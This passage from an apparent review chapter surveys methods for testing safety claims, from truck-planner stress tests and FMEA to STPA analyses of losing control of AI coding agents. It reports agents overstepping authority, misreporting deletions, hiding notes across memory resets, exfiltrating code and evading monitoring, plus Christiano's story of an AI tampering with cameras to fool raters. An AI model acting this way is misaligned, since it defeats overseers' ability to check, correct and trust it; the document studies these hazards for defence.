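Researchers had tried such methods almost entirely on simple academic driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues then applied two of them to a commercial planner for driverless trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method trained a diffusion model,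 the kind behind many image generators, to produce dangerous patterns of error. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

The 94.6% measures how good the program became at causing collisions, not the system's failure rate. Its collisions tended to follow a single pattern and were far less probable than the nine from the diffusion model (an average log-probability of −2,870 against −1,491). This is odd for a method meant to find the most probable failure. Warner and colleagues had limited time for training and tuning, so the search probably stopped well short of the optimum. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) treats convergence on a single failure as a general drawback of falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing.

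Warner and colleagues assumed the largest errors that a sensor requirement might permit, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. They did not measure the errors of real sensors either. The collisions show how the planner can behave with sensors that only just meet such a requirement. Trucks with better sensors should do at least as well.

### Importance sampling

A designer who wants a failure rate could simulate ordinary operation and count. But if a sensor gap affects 1 stop in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 simulated stops will contain no gap at all more than a third of the time. Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

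estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)), summed over the runs that fail

Here N is the number of runs, p(xᵢ) is the probability of the conditions in run i in real use, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulation. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 dry stops and put a sensor gap in half of them. Each of the 500 or so collisions gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to about 1, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of 1 in 1,000.

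This estimate is correct only for dry days, because the simulation contained no rain. With rain, the true rate is about 51 in 1,000. The formula works only if the simulation can produce every kind of failure, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that when failures fall into several groups, importance sampling can miss entire groups, which biases the estimate.

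Simulating only a little rain makes the estimate unreliable. If it rains in only 1 simulated stop in 1,000, each rain collision gets a weight of 0.05/0.001 = 50. A batch of 1,000 runs could easily contain none, one or two rain collisions, so rain's estimated contribution to the collision rate would be 0%, 5% or 10%.

The estimate can also be no more accurate than p. Simulation cannot show that 1 day in 20 is wet, so that figure has to come from another source.

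Language models are an exception, because running the model gives the exact probability of any output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate how often random sampling will produce a given failure on a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's weights, the numbers set in training, until the failure becomes common. It then samples from the altered model and reweights each output to account for its probability under the original.

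The method estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to check, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The estimates are rough; on the smaller of two models, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. Both models were tiny by current standards, at roughly 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so much sampling. A rate for one fixed prompt also doesn't measure how often users send similar prompts.

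*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds a cross-check by calculating two estimates from one batch of amplified failures, one by reweighting and one by extending a straight line through the logarithm of the failure rate. Reweighting doesn't assume a linear trend, but it can miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust at least one of them.

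### Fault injection

Fault injection means breaking parts of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. For example, testers can discard the scanner's data to produce a fault such as a missing sensor reading. Rain is not a fault, because it doesn't break anything on the truck.

One of the most direct ways to test a claim about a system's architecture is to replace a component with one designed to misbehave. If a monitor is supposed to stop a truck "whatever the learned planner does", testers can replace the planner with a program that always accelerates and see whether the monitor stops the truck.

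In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024) corrupted the neural networks of two driving systems. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that supports more than 250 car models, and Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a fully autonomous research system. In each simulated drive, the researchers flipped two bits in a single weight to imitate a memory error. OpenPilot's network has nearly 6 billion places for such an error, so they ranked the weights by their estimated contribution to the network's accuracy and concentrated on those ranked highest. They counted a hazard when the car followed another too closely or strayed too far out of its lane at speed.

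| Where the fault was | OpenPilot drives with a hazard | LBC drives with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 500 most important weights | 10.8% | 12% |
| 50 most important weights | 22.7% | 14% |

Every hazard in LBC ended in an accident, while no more than 0.5% of the OpenPilot drives in any group did. Schmedding and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenPilot's safety checks, which return control to the driver and which LBC lacks. This is decent evidence that the arrangement of parts matters, although the two systems differ in many other ways and OpenPilot's arrangement depends on a driver who takes over in time.

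The 22.7% applies to 50 weights out of 5.8 million. About one in 116,000 random memory errors in the network would hit one of them.

Testers can break an AI agent's tools in the same way. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 tasks and alters the tools' responses in 182 of them, for instance by returning an error message or leaving out data. The best of six models handled 74.8% of all the tasks correctly. To be marked correct, an agent also had to call the expected tools in the expected order, which means many of the failures are mistakes but not dangerous ones. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent platforms in the test.

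### Stress tests of AI agents

An agent that runs on a language model can meet so many situations that writing stress cases by hand is slow. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) automated most of the work in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They divided the risks into 16 kinds, and experts wrote seven scenarios for each. A language model then generated more, and 60 per kind passed filtering, which brought the total to 1,072. Each scenario gives the agent a job, some simulated tools and a limit on its authority. Another model plays a user who presses the agent to overstep that limit. After at most four exchanges, a judge model labels the whole run safe or unsafe.

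In one run, the agent was handling a building permit. According to a summary, the building had passed every inspection, but the underlying records listed a fire-safety reinspection as pending. The agent opened the records, reported no discrepancy, and closed out the permit after the user pointed to the deadline.

Across 12 agents, the judges labelled an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. The rate ranged from under 10% for two Claude models to over 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. Several of the models were already old, so the average describes current agents poorly.

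Jia and colleagues then traced 170 unsafe runs back to their causes. The main cause was poor reasoning about authority in 48 runs, giving in to pressure in 40, misreading the context in 29 and failing to think through the consequences in 26. In 93 of the runs, the first unsafe step came within the agent's first two turns. But when they raised the conversation limit from four exchanges to ten in 180 scenarios, the unsafe share rose from 43.3% to 49.4%.

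Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 78% of comparisons, and pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in 80% of runs. The judge is precise enough to distinguish a model with 10% unsafe runs from one with 80%, but not to rank two models a few points apart. The agents with fewer unsafe runs tended to make more progress on their tasks, which suggests they weren't safer just because they refused to act.

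These scenarios are limited as tests of architectural claims because they test the model's restraint, by giving the agent a tool it must not use and checking whether it uses it. A designer could instead build the permit tool so that it won't run without a supervisor's confirmation. The agent could not then use it to close out the permit without that confirmation, whatever it had concluded from the summary. Jia and colleagues accept that permission controls can contain some overreach, but think that losing track of the goal or trusting a misleading context depends more on the agent itself.

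In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used people instead of generated scenarios to search for failures. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their machines. In one of the eleven case studies, an agent tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Another agent refused a direct request for sensitive personal data, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

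Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, and they say they did not try to estimate how often the failures occur. Their design would not have allowed an estimate, because the researchers were free to keep trying until something worked. They also describe attempts that failed. The agents ran with few technical restrictions, on buggy, early-stage software. The study therefore refutes the idea that a capable model will reliably obey only its owner, but it can't refute a claim about a restriction that the agents didn't have.

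AI companies run stress tests of this sort before releasing a model. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another in simulated conversations and then scores its behaviour. The first study used 111 starting instructions to test 14 models, and Petri elicited deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other things. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to counter evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed the tool's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

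*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's procedure, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The investigating model can invent users and tool results, write part of the tested model's replies, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Rewinding makes the audit a search, much like falsification but without a robustness formula, so its scores don't measure the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

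Comparisons between models are easier to defend. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had done better on the audit than three of its other models. But Anthropic chose the cases used to assess its own models. One system card, the report that accompanies a new model, shows that Anthropic also considers reports from pilot users and monitoring of internal use, which are closer to typical conditions.

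### The objection that extreme cases are unfair

Given enough freedom, a tester can make almost any system fail, so a failure under extreme conditions may reveal very little about ordinary use. Warner and colleagues' results lend this some support. They classed four of the nine collisions from the diffusion model as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. (Whether a better planner would have avoided getting into that position is another matter, and a limit on braking doesn't settle it.)

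Whether a single failure refutes a safety claim depends on the claim. "The monitor will always stop the truck" is universal, so one failure refutes it, however unusual the circumstances. Shapira and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while it takes a great deal of evidence to show that it is robust. Corso and colleagues add that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something bad never happens. A claim that something good eventually happens is harder to refute, because it may still happen later.

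A stress case refutes a safety claim only if the failure can occur where the system will operate. A failure in rain refutes the brochure's claim for a truck in an open yard in Hamburg, but not for one that never leaves a dry warehouse. A search over simulated conditions therefore needs justified limits, based for example on a sensor requirement or weather records. Otherwise, it may find failures in conditions that could never occur.

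Testing under extreme conditions can also be useful when it finds no failure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw if one existed. The 2,000 random runs of the commercial truck planner were not a severe test, because the targeted searches later found collisions in the same scenario.

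The objection is strongest against claims about rates, but a stress case can refute even those if someone knows how often its conditions arise. Suppose the claim is fewer than one collision per 10 million operating hours, and the truck makes an emergency stop once every 1,000 hours. If 1 stop in 20 is on a wet surface, the truck will have a rain collision about every 20,000 hours, which is 500 times the claimed rate. Sensor gaps alone would cause a collision every million hours, which is ten times the claimed rate.

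This calculation isn't possible with the 47.1% from ForesightSafety-SAGE, because each kind of risk gets 67 scenarios regardless of how often it comes up in practice.

A search can also vary only the factors its designers included. Warner and colleagues varied the perceived position of one vehicle, so their search could not have revealed that the truck brakes badly on wet roads, however long it ran.

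## Failure-mode walkthroughs: following each thing that can go wrong

In a failure-mode walkthrough, reviewers start from each part or command in the design. They need a description of the design and people who understand it, but no simulator.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a walkthrough that lists each part's failure modes and their effects in a table. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, and it later spread to aviation, carmaking and health care. A team usually works in this order:

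1. List the parts of the system and what each one does.
2. For each function, list the ways it can fail. It may stop altogether, work only partly, cut in and out, or act when it shouldn't.
3. Follow each failure upwards, from the part itself to the whole system.
4. Write down the possible causes, and how anyone would notice the failure before it does harm.
5. Choose a remedy, then go through the row again with the remedy in place.

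Here is one row for the yard truck's laser scanner, set out vertically.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Laser scanner; measures the gap to the nearest obstacle |
| Failure mode | The scanner keeps sending its last reading |
| Cause | The scanner's software hangs |
| Effect on the monitor | The monitor receives a constant gap of, say, 20 m and never orders braking |
| Effect on the truck | If the planner doesn't brake either, the truck hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
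| Detection | None; a constant gap is normal when the truck is standing still |
| Remedy | The scanner numbers its readings, and the monitor brakes if no new number arrives for 0.08 s |

If the scanner takes 25 readings a second, two readings take 0.08 s. The truck travels 0.8 m while the monitor waits, so it stops 0.2 m short of the obstacle instead of 1 m. A wait of 0.1 s would use up the whole margin. The 0.08 s wait avoids the collision but does not meet the safety claim, so the monitor should also start braking a little earlier.

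The last step in the procedure is easy to skip. With the remedy in place, a loose cable that interrupts the readings will stop the truck in the middle of the lane. This is much better than a collision, but it should have its own row in the table.

### The risk priority number

An FMEA of a whole truck can run to hundreds of rows, and the team has to decide which to deal with first. The traditional way is to score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for its severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in advance, with 10 as the worst score on each scale. The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

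RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

The failure mode with the highest risk priority number comes first. The statistician Donald Wheeler objects to this practice in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), and a small example shows why.

Suppose the team expects a frozen scanner to wreck a trailer at worst. The team scores that row 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detectability. Another row covers dust, which causes false readings and makes the truck brake unnecessarily. That row scores 3, 8 and 8, so multiplying the three scores gives 192 for both rows.

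Then a forklift driver mentions that people walk through the yard. A frozen scanner could injure someone, so the team raises its severity from 8 to 9. The team also learns that the needless stops caused by dust make trailers miss their departure times, and raises that severity from 3 to 4. The frozen scanner now has an RPN of 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, and the dust has 4 × 8 × 8 = 256. These one-point increases have ranked the dust, which is a nuisance, above a failure that could injure someone.

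The scores are ranks, so they show which of two ratings is higher but not by how much. If 3 on the occurrence scale means once a year and 8 means once a day, dust (scored 8) causes trouble 365 times as often as a frozen scanner (scored 3). The formula treats it as 8/3, or about 2.7, times as often.

The ranking also depends on how the team numbers its severity scale. If it labels the same ten levels 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the original two rows come to 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 and 2 × 8 × 8 = 128. They no longer tie, although the team's judgment of each failure is unchanged. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that the RPN scale has gaps and that very different failures can share a number. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN.

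Multiplying the scores would be fine if they were real quantities. William Levinson, replying to Wheeler's column, proposes using probabilities and a dollar cost instead, so that the product estimates what a failure will cost. He concedes that these figures are much harder to get in practice than in theory.

Other users who replied defend the RPN as a rough aid. Levinson points out that FMEA textbooks tell teams to deal with any very severe failure mode, however low its other scores. Tom Hopper, who works in product development, first sorts failure modes into three classes by severity and uses the RPN only within each class. Christopher Vallee thinks the scores work if a team defines them clearly and applies them consistently. Working at a height of 10 feet is less dangerous than working at 1,000 feet, but if it leads to 60 incidents a month, preventing those incidents may still be the better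 way to spend money.

Wheeler would keep the three scores but write them side by side instead of multiplying them, which gives 938 for the frozen scanner and 488 for the dust. Sorting these codes ranks failures by severity first, then occurrence, then detectability. One reader asked whether 811 is really worse than 799. The rule ranks a failure that almost never happens above a slightly milder one that happens all the time and that nobody can detect.

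For a safety claim, ranking failures by severity first still seems the better default, because needless stops don't add up to an injury, however many there are. In 2019 a joint handbook for the American and German car industries also dropped the risk priority number (RPN), replacing it with a rating called action priority.

Arguing over scores can distract from the content of the rows. Jim Venes, another reader, complains that teams debate the numbers while their failure modes are vague and the causes they list are irrelevant. Even Wheeler, who never uses FMEA, thinks that doing one before production can reveal something the designers overlooked and is better than doing nothing.

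### HAZOP and fault trees

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, uses a fixed list of guide words such as *no*, *less*, *reverse* and *late*. Reviewers apply each word to something that should flow through the system and work out the consequences. The list makes it harder for them to stop after the most obvious failure. For the monitor's brake command, *no* means the command never arrives, *less* means the brakes engage only partly, *reverse* means a command releases the brakes, and *late* means the command arrives after the truck has passed the 13 m mark. Like FMEA, HAZOP works from the bottom up, from a local deviation to its effect on the whole truck.

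A fault tree starts at the top with an outcome, such as the truck hitting a trailer, and the analyst works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. Fault trees can therefore capture combinations of failures that FMEA tends to miss, because FMEA teams normally assume that only one thing fails at a time.

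The truck hits the trailer only if the planner fails to brake and the monitor fails to stop the truck. Suppose the planner fails in 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor in 1 in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in 1 approach in 10 million. But if both rely on the same laser scanner, and it freezes in 1 approach in 100,000, each freeze disables both at once. Collisions are then about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the failures were independent. A carefully drawn fault tree will show the scanner under both branches.

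### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The truck's team followed its risk priority numbers and dealt with the needless stops first. The monitor now orders braking only after five consecutive readings show an obstacle within 13 m, because dust rarely causes five false readings in a row. With this change, needless stops are no longer a problem.

It also delays the brake command. The fifth reading comes four intervals of 0.04 s after the first, so the total delay rises from 0.2 s to 0.36 s. The truck covers 3.6 m in that time, which leaves 9.4 m for braking. Over that distance, the square of its speed falls from 100 to 100 − 2 × 5 × 9.4 = 6, so it hits a parked trailer at about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h). This happens even though the scanner delivered every reading on time, the monitor applied its rule correctly, and the brakes performed as the claim requires.

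System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant for hazards like this one. In this walkthrough, reviewers ask how each control action could be unsafe even if no part fails. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

The reviewers begin with losses and hazards. They then state the opposite of the truck's hazard as a constraint on the design, which must ensure that the truck can always stop in time.

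Next they draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and components give commands, which receive them, and what information comes back. The yard supervisor sets routes and speed limits for the planner. The planner and the monitor both send commands to the brake controller, and the scanner reports the gap to the planner and the monitor. The supervisor hears about every needless stop but receives no report of how close a truck came to a trailer. Complaints therefore push the design towards braking later, without any opposing pressure.

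Reviewers then look for unsafe control actions by checking each command in the diagram for four ways it could lead to a hazard.

| Way of being unsafe | The monitor's brake command |
|---|---|
| Not giving it | The monitor doesn't order braking for a trailer 13 m ahead |
| Giving it | The monitor orders full braking while another truck is following closely |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The monitor orders braking when the gap is already down to 11.4 m |
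| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The monitor releases the brakes while the truck is still rolling |

Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a correct command could fail to prevent the hazard. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, sort these into four classes, following a method by John Thomas. The truck has an example of each:

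- The information is right, but the decision is unsafe. The monitor has a correct gap and waits for five readings.
- The information is wrong or late, as when the scanner freezes.
- The decision is right, but the command doesn't get through. A planner command that arrives through a maintenance port overrides the monitor.
- The command gets through, but the truck doesn't respond as expected, because the yard is wet.

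In STPA, a controller's process model is its representation of what it controls. The monitor's formula contains such a model, which includes a reaction time of 0.2 s. The team didn't change that figure when they added the five-reading rule. Changing it to 0.36 s moves the braking point out to 14.6 m, and the truck again stops 1 m short.

### Do component methods miss hazards that arise from interaction?

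Carlucci and colleagues considered FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees for their study of an AI company and rejected all three. They argue that FMEA catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to hazards that arise from their interactions. Fault trees trace bad outcomes back to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. HAZOP needs well-defined steps with a clear design intent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, similarly argues that engineers can't understand failures in a complex system by examining its parts separately, but concedes that other systematic methods may identify the same causes.

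Reliability engineers who use FMEA on AI extend it beyond components. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply it at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its results, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents with its governance. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and its language model presents it as current. A technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, even though no single component seems to have failed.

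A table of failure modes can include interactions between agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe, and they describe six failure modes that arise between agents. In one, agents that run on similar models all fail on the same input. In another, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.

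Part of the dispute is about what counts as a component. "The brake command arrives late" fits into an FMEA row, but the next column, where the team records a cause, is harder to fill in. Reviewers who expect a broken part will write down a slow processor or a faulty cable. Nothing on the form prompts them to add the time for five readings to the time the brakes need, since the sensing and the braking are both working normally. With STPA, reviewers still have to do the addition themselves, but they search the whole control loop for reasons the command could be late.

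A good FMEA team might do that anyway. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Mylius ran an FMEA on the system they studied, so neither study shows that FMEA would have missed what STPA found. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare what each method found with the failures that later happened.

### Two walkthroughs of AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, in which an AI agent runs research experiments inside the company that developed it. The agent can read valuable code and search the web, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The loss to prevent is the theft of the company's code. Two AI monitors check the agent's work and refer suspicious results to a human auditor, and a "blue team" can shut down the deployment.

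Mylius worked out scenarios for four unsafe control actions from a longer list. In one, the blue team notices that the agent is trying to send code out of the company but delays the shutdown because the company wants the research finished. The team decides that closer monitoring is enough, and the code gets out. In another, the company wipes the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent has hidden notes in files that it has permission to edit. The agent can therefore carry information from one task to the next even if the memory reset works perfectly and the file permissions are exactly as intended.

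The safety case sketch left several of these causes unaddressed, which Mylius sees as evidence that STPA can find what unstructured analysis misses. The comparison is weak because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and an analyst who spent the same time on it without a method might also have added to it. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is better evidence that STPA takes a manageable amount of work, although the pilot concerned the reliability of online services.

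In a broader study published in June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues asked how a company could lose control of a coding agent that it uses internally, meaning that people could no longer check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic company from the safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards that AI companies publish, and assumed that it has sandboxes, monitoring, human code review and reporting channels. They then used three methods.

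**Gaps in the published rules.** Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks an early description of a system for missing pieces. For every control action, the analyst asks who carries it out, what it acts on, and what information comes back. AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one by combining company documents with existing laws. They modeled it as 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

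Technical controls such as access limits and monitoring are described in some detail, and most of the problems there are about whether the controls are fast or extensive enough. The larger holes concern who is in charge. Four control actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk
- pausing or restricting the agent
- reporting incidents to the regulator

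California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, already requires the risk assessments and the incident reports. The documents name an executive who can allow temporary use of a model before its full audit, but they don't name anyone with equivalent authority to reduce its use.

These are gaps in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may well have someone in charge without announcing it. Combining documents from several companies could also hide gaps, because one company's detailed rules may obscure another's lack of them. Still, outsiders can't rely on a pause mechanism if no document names the person who can trigger it.

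**A shutdown that comes too late.** For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler model with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which acts on the company's code. In one of the unsafe control actions they found, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have seen the problem in time but waited for approval, or a warning in the monitoring system may have reached the team late.

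As with the truck's brakes, the command to stop an agent can come too late even when every part works as designed. In the public documents that give a figure, human review begins about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, while some tasks take an agent hours or a whole day. On an eight-hour task, a reviewer might first look at the agent's opening steps eight and a half hours after it took them. Some automatic controls block actions immediately, but only actions they classify as dangerous.

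Mylius also found that shutdown could come too late, in this case because of commercial pressure. The agreement is unsurprising, because reviewers who use STPA ask whether each command could come too late. The causes are more informative because they call for different remedies. A faster monitoring system would fix slow information, but not procedural delays or commercial pressure.

**Ordinary work that wears controls down.** The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for systems in which nothing fails and every control exists. The analyst describes the work as a set of connected activities, each of which varies a little from day to day, and asks what happens when several of them are at the lax end of acceptable at once. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. They found four patterns:

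- Controls drift together. Exceptions to permissions pile up, staff remove alerts that never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers doesn't. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all in the same direction, so controls that should back each other up weaken at the same time.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
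- Code written by the agent fills the codebase, including the tests. If the agent has a systematic bias, the bias ends up in the tests that should catch it.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. They then check whether the code matches the explanation, when they should be judging the code independently. Giving them more time doesn't solve this.

The first and third take months to develop, and the second happens in a day. The truck's needless stops are a minor example of the first, in which staff complaints gradually weaken a safeguard that never fails.

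Carlucci and colleagues also report the patterns they rejected. In one, the agent leaked information through the side effects of its work, which was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. Another, the gradual decay of the control software, was just ordinary software maintenance. These rejections are worth reporting because a list of hazards is more credible when readers know that some candidates were left out.

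Carlucci and colleagues based the four patterns only on descriptions of how people are supposed to do their jobs, although FRAM is designed for observing how people really do them. They say that confirming the patterns would take operational data that only the developers have. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate that assumption, and such evasion is one of the main worries about losing control of AI.

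### Different analysts, different hazards

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same sources would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to inspection. Their results are one defensible application of each method.

A comparison of the two STPA studies supports this. Both concern an AI agent inside the company that makes it. Mylius identified 18 hazards, while Carlucci and colleagues identified eight. Mylius modelled the two monitors and the auditor as separate entities, whereas Carlucci and colleagues combined the monitoring into a single safety team. Their diagram has no separate box for a persuadable auditor, who is central to one of Mylius's scenarios. Some of the difference arises because one study was about stolen code and the other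 about control of the codebase.

Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to generate roughly 250 loss scenarios and another to group them into 35 general types. People checked the individual scenarios, but the researchers warn that using a model can skew which scenarios come up and that the list may be incomplete.

The completeness of the diagram matters most when a walkthrough finds nothing. If reviewers find a path around the truck's monitor, an engineer can check it by inspecting the wiring, regardless of who found it or how. If they find no path, they may have left it out of the diagram. They can't find an unsafe command from a maintenance port that they never drew. A second team could check for such omissions with little extra work by drawing its own diagram before seeing the first.

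Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their hazards. They argue that without data on how often the hazards occur, any estimate of likelihood would give a false impression of precision. This is more cautious than using the risk priority number, but it leaves a company with a long list and no advice on where to start.

### A list of failure modes for AI agents

Engineers who write an FMEA for a brake can draw on decades of records of how brakes fail. Such records are only now appearing for AI agents. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed problem reports and code fixes from 40 open-source projects. They examined 385 faults by hand and sorted them into 34 types, 14 categories and four broad areas.

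| Area | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | A faulty stopping rule lets an agent keep running |
| Context and memory | 67 | One step returns nothing where the next expects a pair of values, and the program crashes |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Answers from several agents working in parallel come out jumbled |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A database deletion goes wrong, and no error message appears |

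(The printed counts add up to 370, so 15 of the 385 faults are missing from them.)

For each fault, Shah and colleagues also recorded the symptom that developers noticed and the underlying cause, which is much of what goes into an FMEA row. The most common cause was a mismatch in data formats, often because a language model produces loosely structured text for software that requires a strict format. The second most common cause was changes in third-party software that the agent depends on.

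Some symptoms indicate their cause much more reliably than others. A changed dependency was responsible for 26 of 28 software installation failures, while 19 of 45 crashes from unhandled errors occurred because the system had not passed errors properly between its parts. An agent's fault may also become visible only several steps after it occurs, so a reviewer filling in the detection column should ask where in the sequence it will first appear and what the agent can do before then.

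Most of the entries are ordinary software faults. The largest category, with 72 faults, involves installing and updating the software that agents need. Strange behaviour by the agent, such as ignoring its assigned role, was the symptom in only 24 cases. The counts are skewed this way because they come from reports, which people file about software that crashes or won't install. An agent that closes a building permit without authority, as one did in a stress test, may produce no error to report.

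Shah and colleagues asked 145 developers to check the list. About 84% said it broadly matched their experience, and the average relevance rating was 3.97 out of 5. The developers also named problems the list should cover more explicitly. One pointed out that many outputs have the right format but are logically wrong. Others mentioned agents that misread each other's messages, agents that keep calling paid services after finishing the job, and approval steps that get stuck or that the system fails to enforce. Approval failures matter for any claim that an agent can't act without a supervisor's confirmation.

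The table by Pan and colleagues covers some of this. Its 12 failure modes include unsafe actions, false information planted in an agent's memory, and an agent escaping its test environment. For unsafe actions, it lists causes such as unclear instructions and excessive permissions, warning signs such as attempts to use destructive commands, and remedies such as an independent check before the agent acts. These rows are closer to the failures that a safety claim is about, but they are much more general. "Excessive permissions", for example, becomes useful only when a reviewer writes down which permission, on which tool, and what the agent could do with it.

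Neither list can supply the occurrence score for an FMEA. Shah and colleagues counted faults that developers reported and fixed, without knowing how many tasks the agents had carried out. Pan and colleagues note that records of AI failures rarely include how much the systems were used. The 72 dependency faults and 11 tool-calling faults show what developers fixed, and an agent in daily use may fail in quite different proportions.

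## Examining AI designs that have not been built

Some architectural safety claims are about AI systems that exist only as a diagram and some text. Researchers can't run or inspect these systems, whereas engineers who walk through the design of a brake or a coding agent can check their description against the real thing. Researchers therefore examine such claims by argument. One side proposes a design, and the other describes a concrete scenario in which the system works as designed and still causes harm.

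### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks of a way to train a safe AI, then tries to think of a plausible story about how it fails. He looks for stories in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a method if he finds one plausible story, even if it is unlikely, or if the resulting AI couldn't compete with less safe alternatives.

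In his simplest example, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. The failure story goes like this:

1. The AI's model of the world is better than the human raters' understanding of it.
2. Some plans gain influence in ways that the raters can't see in a video.
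3. That influence makes it possible to tamper with the cameras, so that they show a convincing fiction.
4. The fiction looks better than any real future, so the search selects the plan that produces it.

Every part works as designed, as in the truck that brakes too late because its monitor waits for five readings.

Christiano then adds detail to find out whether the story is consistent. In a story about a different method, an AI predicted video by simulating the world atom by atom. This was impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself. He changed the story so that the AI used a coarser model that was still unfamiliar to people, and the problem came back.

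He prefers this to experiments as a first step because it is fast and doesn't depend on knowing what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a method that survives at 25–50%. Even then he expected only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, not a proof of safety. Experiments could still turn up something he had missed.

### Eleven proposals and four criteria

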